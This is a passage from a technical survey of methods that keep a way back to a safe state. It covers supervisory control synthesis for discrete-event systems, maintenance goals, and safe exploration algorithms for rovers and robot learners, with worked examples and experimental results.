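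For some plants, this amounts to a guaranteed return. If slipping is an uncontrollable event, a nonblocking supervisor for the corridor robot from the previous section must keep enough charge in reserve for the robot to get home even if its wheels slip at every move.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

The supervisor comes from a loop that starts with all the plant's states and has two steps.

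1. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.

The loop repeats both steps until a whole round deletes nothing. If it has deleted the starting state, no nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor forbids every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one.

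For example, two jobs in a small workshop each need tools A and B. Job 1 picks up A and then B, while job 2 picks up B and then A. Each job keeps the tools it has picked up until it finishes, then returns both. The marked state is the one with both tools on the rack.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 1. Both tools on the rack (marked) | Job 1 takes A (to 2), or job 2 takes B (to 3) |
| 2. Job 1 has A | Job 1 takes B (to 4), or job 2 takes B (to 6) |
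| 3. Job 2 has B | Job 2 takes A (to 5), or job 1 takes A (to 6) |
| 4. Job 1 has both tools | Job 1 finishes (to 1) |
| 5. Job 2 has both tools | Job 2 finishes (to 1) |
| 6. Job 1 has A, job 2 has B | Nothing |

State 6 is a deadlock because each job is waiting for the tool the other has. If the supervisor can control every pick-up, the loop deletes state 6 and stops. The supervisor then forbids only two steps: job 2 taking B while job 1 has A, and job 1 taking A while job 2 has B. Both jobs can still run, one at a time.

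Suppose that job 2's first pick-up is uncontrollable, perhaps because a worker does it by hand. As before, the first step of the loop deletes state 6. The second step then deletes state 2, because job 2 may take B there and the supervisor can't prevent it. To keep the plant out of state 2, the supervisor has to forbid job 1 from taking A when both tools are on the rack. It must also forbid job 1 from taking A in state 3, where doing so would cause the deadlock directly. Job 1 can therefore never start.

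In state 2 job 1 needs only one more tool, but job 2 might always get to tool B first, because supervisory control has no turns. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) states, in a comparison with related methods, that the environment may win every race.

The supervised workshop never blocks, but it makes only job 2's product. The loop doesn't report this as a failure because the marked state doesn't require job 1 to remain possible. If the designer instead marks state 4, where job 1 has both tools, no path leads there from states 1, 3 and 5 once the loop has deleted states 6 and 2, so the next round deletes those three states too. One of them is the starting state, so no supervisor can keep job 1 possible.

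The designer would then have to change the workshop. If job 2 also picked up A first, the deadlock could not occur, because whichever job had A could always take B. Letting job 1 put A back would also make state 6 harmless, since job 2 could then take A. The supervisor would no longer need to forbid anything, although job 1 might keep picking A up and putting it back forever.

### Why the loop has to look again

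The first step has to be repeated because deleting a state can remove another state's only path to completion. Suppose a machine can either repeat its warm-up or start a run, and a run may end well or jam permanently. The supervisor can prevent the start but not the jam, so the loop deletes the jammed state and then the running state that can lead to it. The machine can still repeat its warm-up but can no longer finish a run, so the next round deletes the warm-up state too.

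Ehlers and colleagues leave out this second check in a proof about a closely related problem. They start with the states that have no way back in the original plant, then add states from which the controller can't avoid the ones already collected. In the example, this would keep the warm-up state, and the machine would warm up forever with no way to finish. Their result is still true, but the proof's construction needs the second check.

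The same loop can enforce other rules, such as the coffee recipes. The designer describes the permitted behaviour with a second automaton that counts grinds and brews. The combined system is in a marked state only if the coffee machine is idle and the second automaton has recorded a permitted sequence. After a third grind, no later events can make the sequence permitted, so the combined system can never reach a marked state again. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a supervisor for the combined system therefore only has to be nonblocking to satisfy the rules as well.

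The wet kitchen in the first section is another example. A robot that crosses the wet floor can still drive home, so it meets the plain return requirement. If its state includes a record of where it has been, and the recovery state is "on the charger with a clean record", it can't return to that state after entering the kitchen. Adding the record increases the number of states, but the designer needs only one kind of calculation.

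### The least restrictive supervisor

The loop produces the least restrictive supervisor, which allows everything that any nonblocking supervisor could allow. It forbids only steps into deleted states, and every nonblocking supervisor must keep the plant out of those states. If a state has no path to a marked state through the remaining states, the plant could reach a marked state from it only through states already ruled out. If an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted one, no supervisor can stop that event.

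Ehlers and colleagues also prove this by merging supervisors. The merged supervisor allows a sequence of events if at least one nonblocking supervisor allows the whole sequence. Each allowed sequence can still continue to a marked state, because the supervisor that allowed it also allows such a continuation. Merging all the nonblocking supervisors therefore gives a single nonblocking supervisor that allows as much as possible.

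If the supervisor must ensure that the plant actually returns, there may be no least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a trolley can shuttle between two stations before it goes to its depot, and the supervisor must make sure that it gets there eventually. One supervisor might allow ten trips between the stations and another eleven. The designer can always raise the limit by one, but without a limit the trolley might never go to the depot. Ehlers and colleagues show this with a small plant of this kind. Requiring only that the plant can return avoids the problem, because the trolley can then shuttle any number of times as long as the way to the depot stays open.

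The least restrictive supervisor is also useful because it separates keeping a safe state reachable from doing the task. It needs no information about the task, and another program can choose any of the events the supervisor allows. But if that program is badly designed, it may never choose the events that lead back to the safe state.

### Factories with many machines

A factory has a state for every combination of its machines' states, so ten machines with five states each give the loop almost ten million states to search. One remedy is to compute a separate supervisor for each rule. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* that these supervisors may each be nonblocking and still block the plant when they work together. For example, if one supervisor closes the left exit of a hall and another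 closes the right, no exit remains, even though each supervisor alone would leave one open. Engineers then have to check for such conflicts and, if necessary, add a coordinator.

Goorden and colleagues looked for plants that don't need synthesis. Engineers of tunnels and other infrastructure tend to build a model from separate components and write rules such as "this motor may start only if that sensor is on". They give conditions under which these components and rules together form a nonblocking, least restrictive supervisor. To check the more general version of these conditions, engineers draw a graph showing which components' rules refer to which other components. If the graph has no cycles, they can skip synthesis; otherwise, they need to run it only for the components in the cycles.

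The two jobs in the workshop form such a cycle, because whether each may pick up a tool depends on what the other has. In a case study of a road tunnel, the method made it possible to compute supervisors where leading algorithms failed. But Goorden and colleagues acknowledge that supervisory control is not widely accepted in industry after 30 years of research.

### Why linear-time logic can't express it

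Computer scientists have a related field, reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a logical formula. The formula is usually in linear-time logic, which judges each run of the system separately. Ehlers and colleagues translated the supervisory control problem into this field and had to use a branching-time formula instead:

$$AG\,EF\,q .$$

The formula $AG\,EF\,q$ means that from every state on every path, some path leads to a state where $q$ is true. Here $q$ stands for "the state is marked", and $AG$ and $EF$ are the usual abbreviations for $A\Box$ and $E\Diamond$ from the previous section.

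Lamport's argument from the first section shows why. Forbidding an event removes some of a system's runs and adds none, so every linear-time formula that was true stays true. But the system may no longer be able to return to its safe state. For example, a coffee machine that is forbidden to pour can't return to idle once somebody has pressed the button.

Finding a supervisor is trivial if the only demand is that every completed sequence of events be legal, as Ehlers and colleagues point out, because it is enough to test the supervisor that forbids every controllable event. If even that supervisor allows an illegal sequence, all the others will too, since they allow at least as much. Requiring the supervisor to be nonblocking makes the problem harder because forbidding an event may remove the way back. In the workshop with the uncontrollable pick-up, a supervisor that forbids everything it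 can would let job 2 take B and then prevent it from ever taking A.

### Factories that never finish

In the original theory, every task is a finite sequence of events that ends in a marked state. But some systems are supposed to run forever, and their requirements concern the whole infinite run. For example, a packing line may have to ship every crate, assuming that trucks keep arriving. Its designer might ask for a supervisor that guarantees "if trucks keep arriving, every crate gets shipped". If the supervisor controls the yard gate, it can meet this requirement by keeping the gate shut, because the statement is true when no trucks arrive, even if no crate ever leaves.

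Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, describe this kind of cheating and the requirement that excludes it. The supervisor must be non-conflicting, which means that

$$L_f \cap L_P \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{pfx}(\mathcal{L}_f \cap \mathcal{L}_P).$$

The left side contains the finite sequences of events that the supervisor $f$ allows and the plant $P$ can produce. The right side contains the beginnings of infinite runs that the supervisor allows and in which the plant's assumption is true. So whatever has happened so far, it must still be possible for trucks to keep arriving forever. This return requirement makes the agent keep a certain kind of future possible, and no single state would serve as the recovery state.

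Majumdar and Schmuck note that this requirement isn't a linear-time property either, so designers can't just add it to the formula. They turn the problem into an obliging game, in which the controller must achieve its own goal against any opponent while always leaving the opponent a way to achieve a second goal by cooperating. For the packing line, the first goal is the conditional statement about the crates, and the second is that trucks keep arriving. Researchers already knew how to convert obliging games into ordinary games on a larger map, so existing software techniques apply. Thistle's 1995 algorithm solved the same problem, but it was so complicated that Majumdar and Schmuck knew of no implementation.

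Allowing infinite runs has two drawbacks. Obliging games are harder to solve than the games reactive synthesis normally uses, and a least restrictive supervisor may no longer exist.

The non-conflicting requirement protects the plant's assumption, and a designer who also wants a robot to be able to reach a charger has to specify that separately. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, give the example of a robot that moves between five zones. It has to inspect zone 1 repeatedly, stay out of the dangerous zone 4, and recharge in zone 0 or, temporarily, in zone 3. Thistle and Wonham's method for infinite runs produces a supervisor under which the robot can alternate between zone 1 and another zone forever with no chance to recharge, because the method doesn't take the marked states, which are the ones with chargers,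 into account.

Adding the charging zones to the list of places that the robot must keep visiting could lead it to keep recharging and give up its inspections, because it can satisfy the list by visiting any one place on it forever. Jiao and colleagues instead require that the controlled robot be nonblocking, that it never get stuck, and that every infinite run visit a marked state again and again. The last condition makes sense for a robot that will certainly need to recharge, but a designer who only wants an emergency exit doesn't need to require regular returns.

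### When disturbances keep coming

A nonblocking supervisor can rely on the environment to help return the plant to a safe state, but sometimes the environment keeps undoing the agent's work instead. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues give the example of a customer service department that has to keep its inbox empty. New requests may arrive faster than anyone can answer them. If the staff work through the inbox whenever they can, it seems wrong to say they are failing to maintain it.

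Baral and colleagues compare two definitions of success. The older one, stabilizability, comes from control theory. A set of desired states is stabilizable if some policy makes the system visit it infinitely often, whatever disturbances occur, without ever getting stuck. The inbox fails this test because a flood of requests could keep it from ever emptying. The test also can't distinguish an overwhelmed department from one that doesn't try.

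Their alternative, $k$-maintainability, asks the agent to return within $k$ steps once the disturbances pause. Let $C$ be the set of all states that the system might enter while the agent follows its policy, with disturbances happening at any time. The policy $k$-maintains the desired set if

$$\text{from every state in } C,\ \text{it reaches the desired set within } k \text{ undisturbed steps.}$$

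If an action has several possible outcomes, this must hold for all of them. A disturbance halfway through may push the agent off course, but the new state is also in $C$, so another $k$ quiet steps are enough from there. The agent doesn't have to know when a pause begins, because it is always heading back.

This guarantees a return within a time limit, as long as the pause lasts. Unlike nonblocking, it doesn't let the agent count on help from uncontrollable events. In the workshop with the uncontrollable pick-up, suppose the agent can also order jobs to continue and finish. If a worker takes B for job 2, the agent needs two undisturbed steps to get both tools back on the rack, one to take A and one to finish. But it still can't start job 1, because no pause would be long enough to end the deadlock.

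Baral and colleagues work through a larger example with two buffers, each of which holds up to three objects. The environment adds objects to the first buffer. The agent can move an object from one buffer to the other, or process and remove an object in the second. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. One sensible policy is to move an object to the second buffer whenever there is room and otherwise to process one. This policy does not achieve stabilizability, because a new object may arrive after every move, and no other policy achieves it either.

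However, the system is 6-maintainable. In the worst case, both buffers are full, with six objects in total. The second buffer holds only three, so to empty the first, the agent has to process three objects and move three, which takes six steps. Emptying both buffers would take nine steps, since all six objects need processing and three of them have to be moved first. A weaker goal, having at most two objects in the first buffer, is stabilizable even without a pause. When that buffer is full, nothing more can arrive, and the agent needs at most two steps to make room.

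A system can also be stabilizable without being maintainable if the agent can get back to the desired state only with the help of an outside event. For example, a machine that has run out of parts may be unable to restart until a delivery arrives. If the delivery is the only thing that can happen next, the machine will certainly restart, so the working state is stabilizable. But it isn't $k$-maintainable for any $k$, because the machine can't restart during a pause in which nothing arrives.

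Linear-time logic can express $k$-maintainability if the model records which states result from a disturbance. The formula requires that, from every point on every run, the system either suffer a disturbance or be in the desired set within $k$ steps. This works because $k$-maintainability, unlike nonblocking, depends on what the current policy does rather than on what the plant could do.

An agent with a separate task can't spend all its time heading back to the recovery state. A designer could also find the states from which some policy $k$-maintains the recovery state, and keep the agent within them while it works on the task. The designer would need to check only the task's own actions, because disturbances can't take the agent out of these states. The definition already covers every state they might lead to.

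The number $k$ is useful only if pauses of that length occur. A guarantee of return within six quiet steps is of little use if an object arrives every five. The definition does not specify how often pauses happen, so the designer needs separate evidence about the environment.

Finding a suitable policy is fairly easy if the states can be listed. Baral and colleagues translate the problem into a simple type of logical rule, so the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the system, or linearly if $k$ is small and fixed. They also prove that the problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If variables describe the states instead, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow exponentially, as it can for Zhao's π-CTL\* goals.

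Every version of the calculation requires knowing in advance which events are possible in each state and where they lead. A rover on unfamiliar ground has to find this out as it drives.

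## A rover on ground it has not mapped

A rover on Mars starts with a map made from orbit. The map shows hills and craters, but it is too coarse to show whether the rover could climb out of every dip, and the rover can't ask an operator about each one. Moldovan and Abbeel used NASA's Mars Science Laboratory as their example. They put its communication delay at 16.6 minutes and estimated that it could drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrived.

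In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed letting a rover explore as long as its chance of getting home is high enough. A rover that avoided every unknown slope would hardly leave its landing site, but assuming that every slope is passable could send it into a crater.

### Home with probability δ

Their definition starts from a belief $\beta$, which gives a probability to each version $P$ of the terrain that the rover might be on. A version of the terrain specifies how likely each move is to succeed. The rover sets out from its home, the recovery state $s_0$, and explores by following an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some time $T$, its operators recall it. From the state it has reached by then, $S_T$, it follows a return policy $\pi_r$. The variable $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the rover ever gets back to $s_0$ and 0 if it doesn't. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

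$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

The innermost expectation is the chance of getting home from $S_T$ on terrain $P$. The middle one averages this chance over when the recall might come and where the rover might be at that time. The outer one averages the result over all the terrains, weighted by the belief. The operators choose the safety level $\delta$. Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the recall is equally likely to come at each step, with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it comes after about a thousand steps on average.

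They allowed $\delta$ below 1 because nearly every physical system has some small chance of being broken by an unlucky run of events. A safety level of 1 would be close to the charger robot's guaranteed return, although it would still allow a door that sticks at random but eventually opens.

In an environment that is ergodic in their sense, where the agent can get from every state to every other, every policy is $\delta$-safe at every level. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter textbook definition, under which the agent must keep visiting every state whatever fixed policy it follows. A building with only ordinary doors is ergodic in the first sense but not the second, because a robot could follow the policy of waiting in the kitchen.

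### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel gave counter-examples to three simpler-looking definitions of safety. One of these definitions lists safe places and puts everywhere else out of bounds. Suppose each outing to a rocky field carries a 10 percent chance that the rover gets stuck for good, and the operators recall it after its last outing. It gets home from one outing with probability 0.9, from two with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and from three with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. At $\delta = 0.8$, a policy of two outings is safe but a policy of three isn't. Both policies visit the same places, so no list of places can allow one and forbid the other. A designer could add a count of outings to the state, but the list would then have to specify combinations of place and count instead of places alone.

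The $\delta$-safe definition requires a single return policy and averages its success over all the possible terrains. It would be a mistake to require only that each terrain have some return policy. Imagine a basin at the bottom of a slope too steep to climb, with two tracks leading out. On half of the possible terrains the upper track leads home and the lower one ends in a pit, and on the other half it is the other way round. Some return policy works on each terrain, so the trip into the basin would count as safe under the weaker requirement. But the rover doesn't know which terrain it is on, so whichever track it takes, it gets home only half the time.

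Averaging the possible terrains before planning can also overstate the rover's chance of getting home. Suppose a ridge lies across the way home, and the rover can either always climb it or never climb it, with equal probability. On the averaged map, each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get over eventually. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so the rover has a 50 percent chance of never getting home.

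### What the average still allows

The definition of $\delta$-safety itself averages over recall times, which makes it more lenient than it looks. Suppose that the operators toss a coin after each outing to the rocky field and recall the rover on heads. A rover that goes out again after every tails gets home with probability

$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac14(0.9)^2+\tfrac18(0.9)^3+\dots=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx 0.82 ,$$

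so a policy with no limit on outings is safe at $\delta = 0.8$. The likely early recalls make up for the unlikely late ones. If the coin happened to come up tails nine times in a row, the rover would have only a 35 percent chance of returning from all ten outings.

Replanning can loosen the requirement further. Turchetta and colleagues note that the 2012 method aims for safety in each round of planning, not across all rounds together. A rover that has just returned from its second outing can plan a third as if it were the first, since 0.9 is above 0.8. Its risk allowance resets each time, so it never has to stop.

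Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route looks better. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips, and can expect to earn about 8,900 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route has earned more than that after 112 trips.

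Risks don't always add up like this. Every outing is a new risk if the 10 percent chance in the rocky field comes from loose stones. But if it comes from not knowing whether a single slope will hold the rover, then a rover that has come back once will come back every time. The belief therefore has to record which outcomes depend on each other. Moldovan and Abbeel allow any such dependence and say that safe exploration usually needs it, because it lets the rover learn about a move before making it. For example, seeing the height of one square changes the predicted outcome of every move into that square.

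### Solving for the return first

These links also make the problem hard. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case quickly. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about getting home. Suppose several rows of three squares lie between a rover and its home, and it must pass through one square in each row. Each square has a condition that must be true, or must be false, for the rover to leave it. The same condition can govern squares in several rows, and may have to be true for one and false for another. The rover assigns equal probability to every combination of true and false conditions. It then has some chance of getting home only if some combination leaves a passable square in every row, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the 3SAT puzzle.

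Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It plans on the averaged map after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. For action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the average of $P$ over the belief. This is never positive, and it is zero if the rover already knows the probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that planning with the penalty never overstates the chance of return. The plan has two steps.

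1. Find the return policy with the highest score $v(s)$ from each state, where arriving home counts as 1 and each step on the way adds its penalty. This score is a lower bound on the chance of getting home.
2. Find the outbound policy that explores the most, subject to

$$E^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_{t}\Big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\Big)\;\ge\;\delta .$$

In this sum, $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the recall comes at the current step, and $v(S_t)$ is the bound on getting home from there. The other term penalizes uncertain moves on the way out. The superscript $\gamma p$ means that the rover moves on the averaged map and that each step is the last with probability $1-\gamma$. The return policy doesn't depend on the outbound one, so the algorithm can solve for it separately. Finding each policy is a standard linear programming problem, and the rover solves both again after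 every move with an updated belief.

A slope that the rover can either always or never climb shows how the penalty works. If the chance that it is climbable is $q$, the penalty for each attempt is $-2q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.8$, this is $-0.32$. Without the penalty, the averaged map gives $v = 1$, because the rover could keep trying. With it,

$$v = 0.8\cdot 1 + 0.2\,v - 0.32, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 0.6 .$$

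The true chance is 0.8, so the bound is safe but overstates the chance of failure as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in one of their test worlds, where a square of unknown height would block the way home at one of its five possible heights. The calculation is also cautious because it leaves out anything the rover might learn on the way back.

### Two thousand metres of Mars

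The first tests of the algorithm used grids whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The rover could go down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the squares around it. On randomly generated grids, the rover explored more of the grid with the safety requirement than without it. The ordinary methods, which assume ergodicity, sent the rover into pits it could not climb out of, which ended its exploration.

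The larger test simulated 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using heights from orbital images. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into squares of 20 by 20 metres and let the rover descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the heights, expressed as the entropy of its belief.

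| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a return requirement soon got stuck in a crater. The requirement helped the task here: even at the strictest setting, a rover with it learned more than twice as much. Lowering the safety level from 0.98 to 0.70 helped much more, but also allowed a far higher risk of losing the rover. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. A rover that planned on the averaged map without the penalty did as badly as the one with no requirement, even at a nominal level of 0.98.

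The experiment was a simulation on one patch of ground, and the planning times reflect the computers and software of 2012. The comparison with the averaged map is less dated because it concerns the method.

### Safe steps that also leave a way back

Four years later, Turchetta and colleagues proposed SafeMDP, an algorithm in which the rover knows where each move would take it but is instead uncertain about which moves are safe. Each move has a safety value and is safe if that value is above a threshold. The rover's safety value is the drop in height from one square to the next, so steep climbs count as unsafe and descents count as safe.

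The rover can't measure every slope in advance, so it relies on the ground being fairly smooth. It models the heights with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole surfaces. This gives every square an estimated height and a margin of error, which shrinks near squares the rover has measured. Each round has three steps.

1. Collect all the squares that are safe even on a pessimistic reading of the margins.
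2. Keep only those that the rover can reach from the previous round's set, and from which it can get back to that set through squares collected in step 1.
3. Among the squares kept, find those where a measurement might show that further squares are safe. Drive to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path and measure.

The rover must be able to return only to the previous round's set, because that set already had a way back to the one before it, and so on to the squares where the rover started. A one-way drop is therefore acceptable if another safe route leads back, as with the fire door in the building with the extra door.

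Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, this rover never makes an unsafe move. They also proved that it eventually explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the designer knows how smooth the ground is, that every move goes where the rover expects, and that the starting squares are safe. Because the algorithm handles safety and return separately, it also avoids the large linear program that the 2012 method solves at every step.

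They tested it on a 120 by 70 metre area in the same region of Mars, divided into squares one metre wide. The area had a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No return condition | Soon reached a square with no safe path to its next target |
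| No safety condition | Crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
| No preference for squares that might open up new ground | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The first section argued that keeping a way back and staying out of bad states don't imply each other, and here the rover failed when either condition was removed. Without the return condition, it obeyed the slope limit at every step and still got stuck. The version without the safety condition still checked for a way back, but the check ruled nothing out. Only the slope limit prevents steep climbs in this model, so without it the model always counted the rover as able to return.

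The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins than the proof requires. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration. They took 30 degrees as the steepest slope the rover could climb and set the threshold at 25 to be careful. Moldovan and Abbeel, citing the same engineering guide, had used 5 degrees, the limit for climbing without slipping. The choice matters because a rover limited to 5 degrees couldn't climb out of a dip with 20-degree sides, while one limited to 25 degrees could.

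### A patrol that someone can call home

Exploration is a simple task, since the rover may go wherever it learns most. *Hierarchical Motion Planning under Probabilistic Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints* (Guo, Liao and colleagues, 2023) combines a return requirement with tasks written in linear-time temporal logic. Its main example is a robot searching a damaged office building. The robot must check the storage rooms, switch off machines, look for victims and take them to a medical station. One-way doors, debris and stairs could trap it.

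The return requirement is also a formula. It has the form

$$\varphi_r=\varphi_r^1\;\land\;\Diamond\Box\,\varphi_r^2 ,$$

which means that the robot must do something on the way, $\varphi_r^1$, and eventually reach its safe states and stay there, $\varphi_r^2$. For example, it may have to leave by a designated exit and then stay at its base. A path home that crosses the wrong exit doesn't count.

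A designer can't simply add this formula to the task. Suppose the task is to visit three rooms again and again forever. A robot that does this never settles at its base, and a robot that settles at its base stops visiting the rooms, so no single policy can do both. Guo and colleagues therefore compute an outbound policy $\mu_o$ for the task and a return policy $\mu_r$ that the robot uses only if someone requests it. They look for the pair with the lowest running cost such that

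$$\Pr(\text{task succeeds under }\mu_o)\ge\chi_o \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\varphi_r \text{ holds under }\mu_r\text{ after a request})\ge\chi_r .$$

As in the 2012 algorithm, they solve for the return first, then use its chance of success from each state to restrict the outbound policy. Their printed restriction adds up these chances over all steps but omits the factor $1-\gamma$ that turned Moldovan and Abbeel's sum into an average. For a robot that starts at its base, the first step alone would bring the total to at least 1, so the robot could meet any bound. The restriction would have no effect without some such weighting. It did have an effect in the experiments, so their program presumably includes the weighting.

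In simulation, they varied the two bounds and measured the average cost over 100 runs. When the robot had no required task, it stayed near its starting point, and raising the return bound $\chi_r$ from 0 to 0.9 increased the cost from 3.0 to 5.8. When it had to complete the task with probability 0.5, the same change reduced the cost from 56.4 to 42.3, and the cost varied much less between runs. This reduction depends on how they scored trapped robots, which received the highest possible cost for the rest of the run. With a required task probability of 0.9, they found no solution for any value of $\chi_r$.

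The calculation grows quickly because the planner has to combine the map with a record of the robot's progress through each formula. Solving the whole problem directly took about 50 minutes for a map with about 5,000 states. Guo and colleagues cut this to about 36 seconds by first planning routes between the few places that matter to the formulas, then planning the task over those routes. Where both methods could find a solution, even on maps with around 100,000 transitions, the shortcut added no more than 5 percent to the cost.

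The researchers also ran a real vehicle in a 5-by-4-metre mock office. Without the return requirement, it reached a medical station through a narrow passage between stairs and got trapped when it tried to leave. With a required return probability of 0.95, it avoided the places it could reach only by the stairs. Unlike the rovers on Mars, this vehicle started with a map that had fairly good probabilities.

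### Practising the way back

Often there isn't even a rough map. A robot arm learning to push a puck across a table has no list of states or probabilities, so it has to learn from its own attempts. After each attempt, someone usually has to put the puck back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains the robot to do this itself by alternating between a forward policy, which does the task, and a reset policy, which returns it to its starting state.

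While it trains, the reset policy also learns a value function, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. If the only reward for a reset is 1 for success, this is the probability that the reset succeeds. Before the robot carries out an action that the forward policy proposes, it checks that

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min} .$$

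If the value is below the threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot drops the action and immediately switches to the reset policy, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. $Q_{\min}$ serves the same purpose as $\delta$, but it applies to each action separately, so a safe start can't make up for a risky step later.

The permitted region grows with the robot's skill, as it does for the novice helicopter pilot. If the reset policy fails after a set number of attempts, a person steps in, which counts as a hard reset. A better policy might have got the robot out, so the failure doesn't prove that it was in a dead end.

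All the experiments were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. On the puck task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually did as well. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up running better, because it spent less of its training stranded at the bottom.

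The weak point is the value estimate. If it is too high for an unfamiliar state, the robot goes in and may not get out, and if it is too low, the robot turns back from harmless places and never learns that they are harmless. Eysenbach and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by training several value functions from different random starting points. With only one, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. In the grid world, a cautious rule that aborted if any estimate fell below a threshold stopped the robot from exploring when the threshold was high. An optimistic rule that aborted only if all the estimates fell below the threshold let it explore efficiently. In the more realistic simulations, the choice of rule made little difference.

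More estimates don't help with a danger the robot has never encountered. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state or a similar one and needed rescuing. If a puck falls off a table, someone can put it back in a few seconds, but there is nobody on Mars to rescue a rover.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, dealt with part of this problem by giving the robot examples of accidents before it started. People can stage these under supervision, or they can come from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. From them, the robot learns to estimate the chance that it will soon violate a constraint, such as hitting an obstacle:

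$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. When the estimate for a proposed action is above a limit, a second policy takes over and steers the robot towards lower risk. The factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes distant accidents count for less. At 0.9, for example, an accident that is certain to happen in twenty steps counts as only 0.12, so a robot on its way into a dead end may get its warning late.

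This method relaxes the return requirement. Thananjeyan and colleagues thought that making a robot able to undo everything could be impractical or inefficient, so theirs only heads for nearby states that seem safe. For instance, if it spills milk, it doesn't have to be able to put the milk back in the carton, though someone may have taught it not to tip the carton over. On six simulated tasks, the robot's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the best earlier method. The ratio was 3 times better for a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles.

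Other researchers have tried to learn directly whether a step is reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes one such method, Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which trains a classifier on pairs of states from the robot's experience. The classifier predicts whether a change from one state to the other is more likely than the change back. A glass on a table often comes before broken glass on the floor but never after it, so the classifier should learn to mark breakage as one-way. Nobody has to label the examples, because the order of events provides the labels. The paper's own method, PAINT, also uses a classifier, which checks whether the robot's current state looks irreversible.

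The order in which a robot has seen events is only rough evidence of whether it can go back. A robot that has always driven from the hall to the workshop and never the other way might mark an ordinary door as irreversible. It may also miss a longer route back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the earlier classifier for this second fault, because the classifier compares states within a fixed window of time and so misses returns that take longer. The classifier also applies one threshold everywhere, which someone has to adjust for each new environment. The 2025 method instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility from experience, with an adjustable horizon, and combines it with an explicit rollback. The robot learns by moving its value estimates towards a target, and the method applies a penalty only when that target, adjusted for reversibility, crosses a limit.

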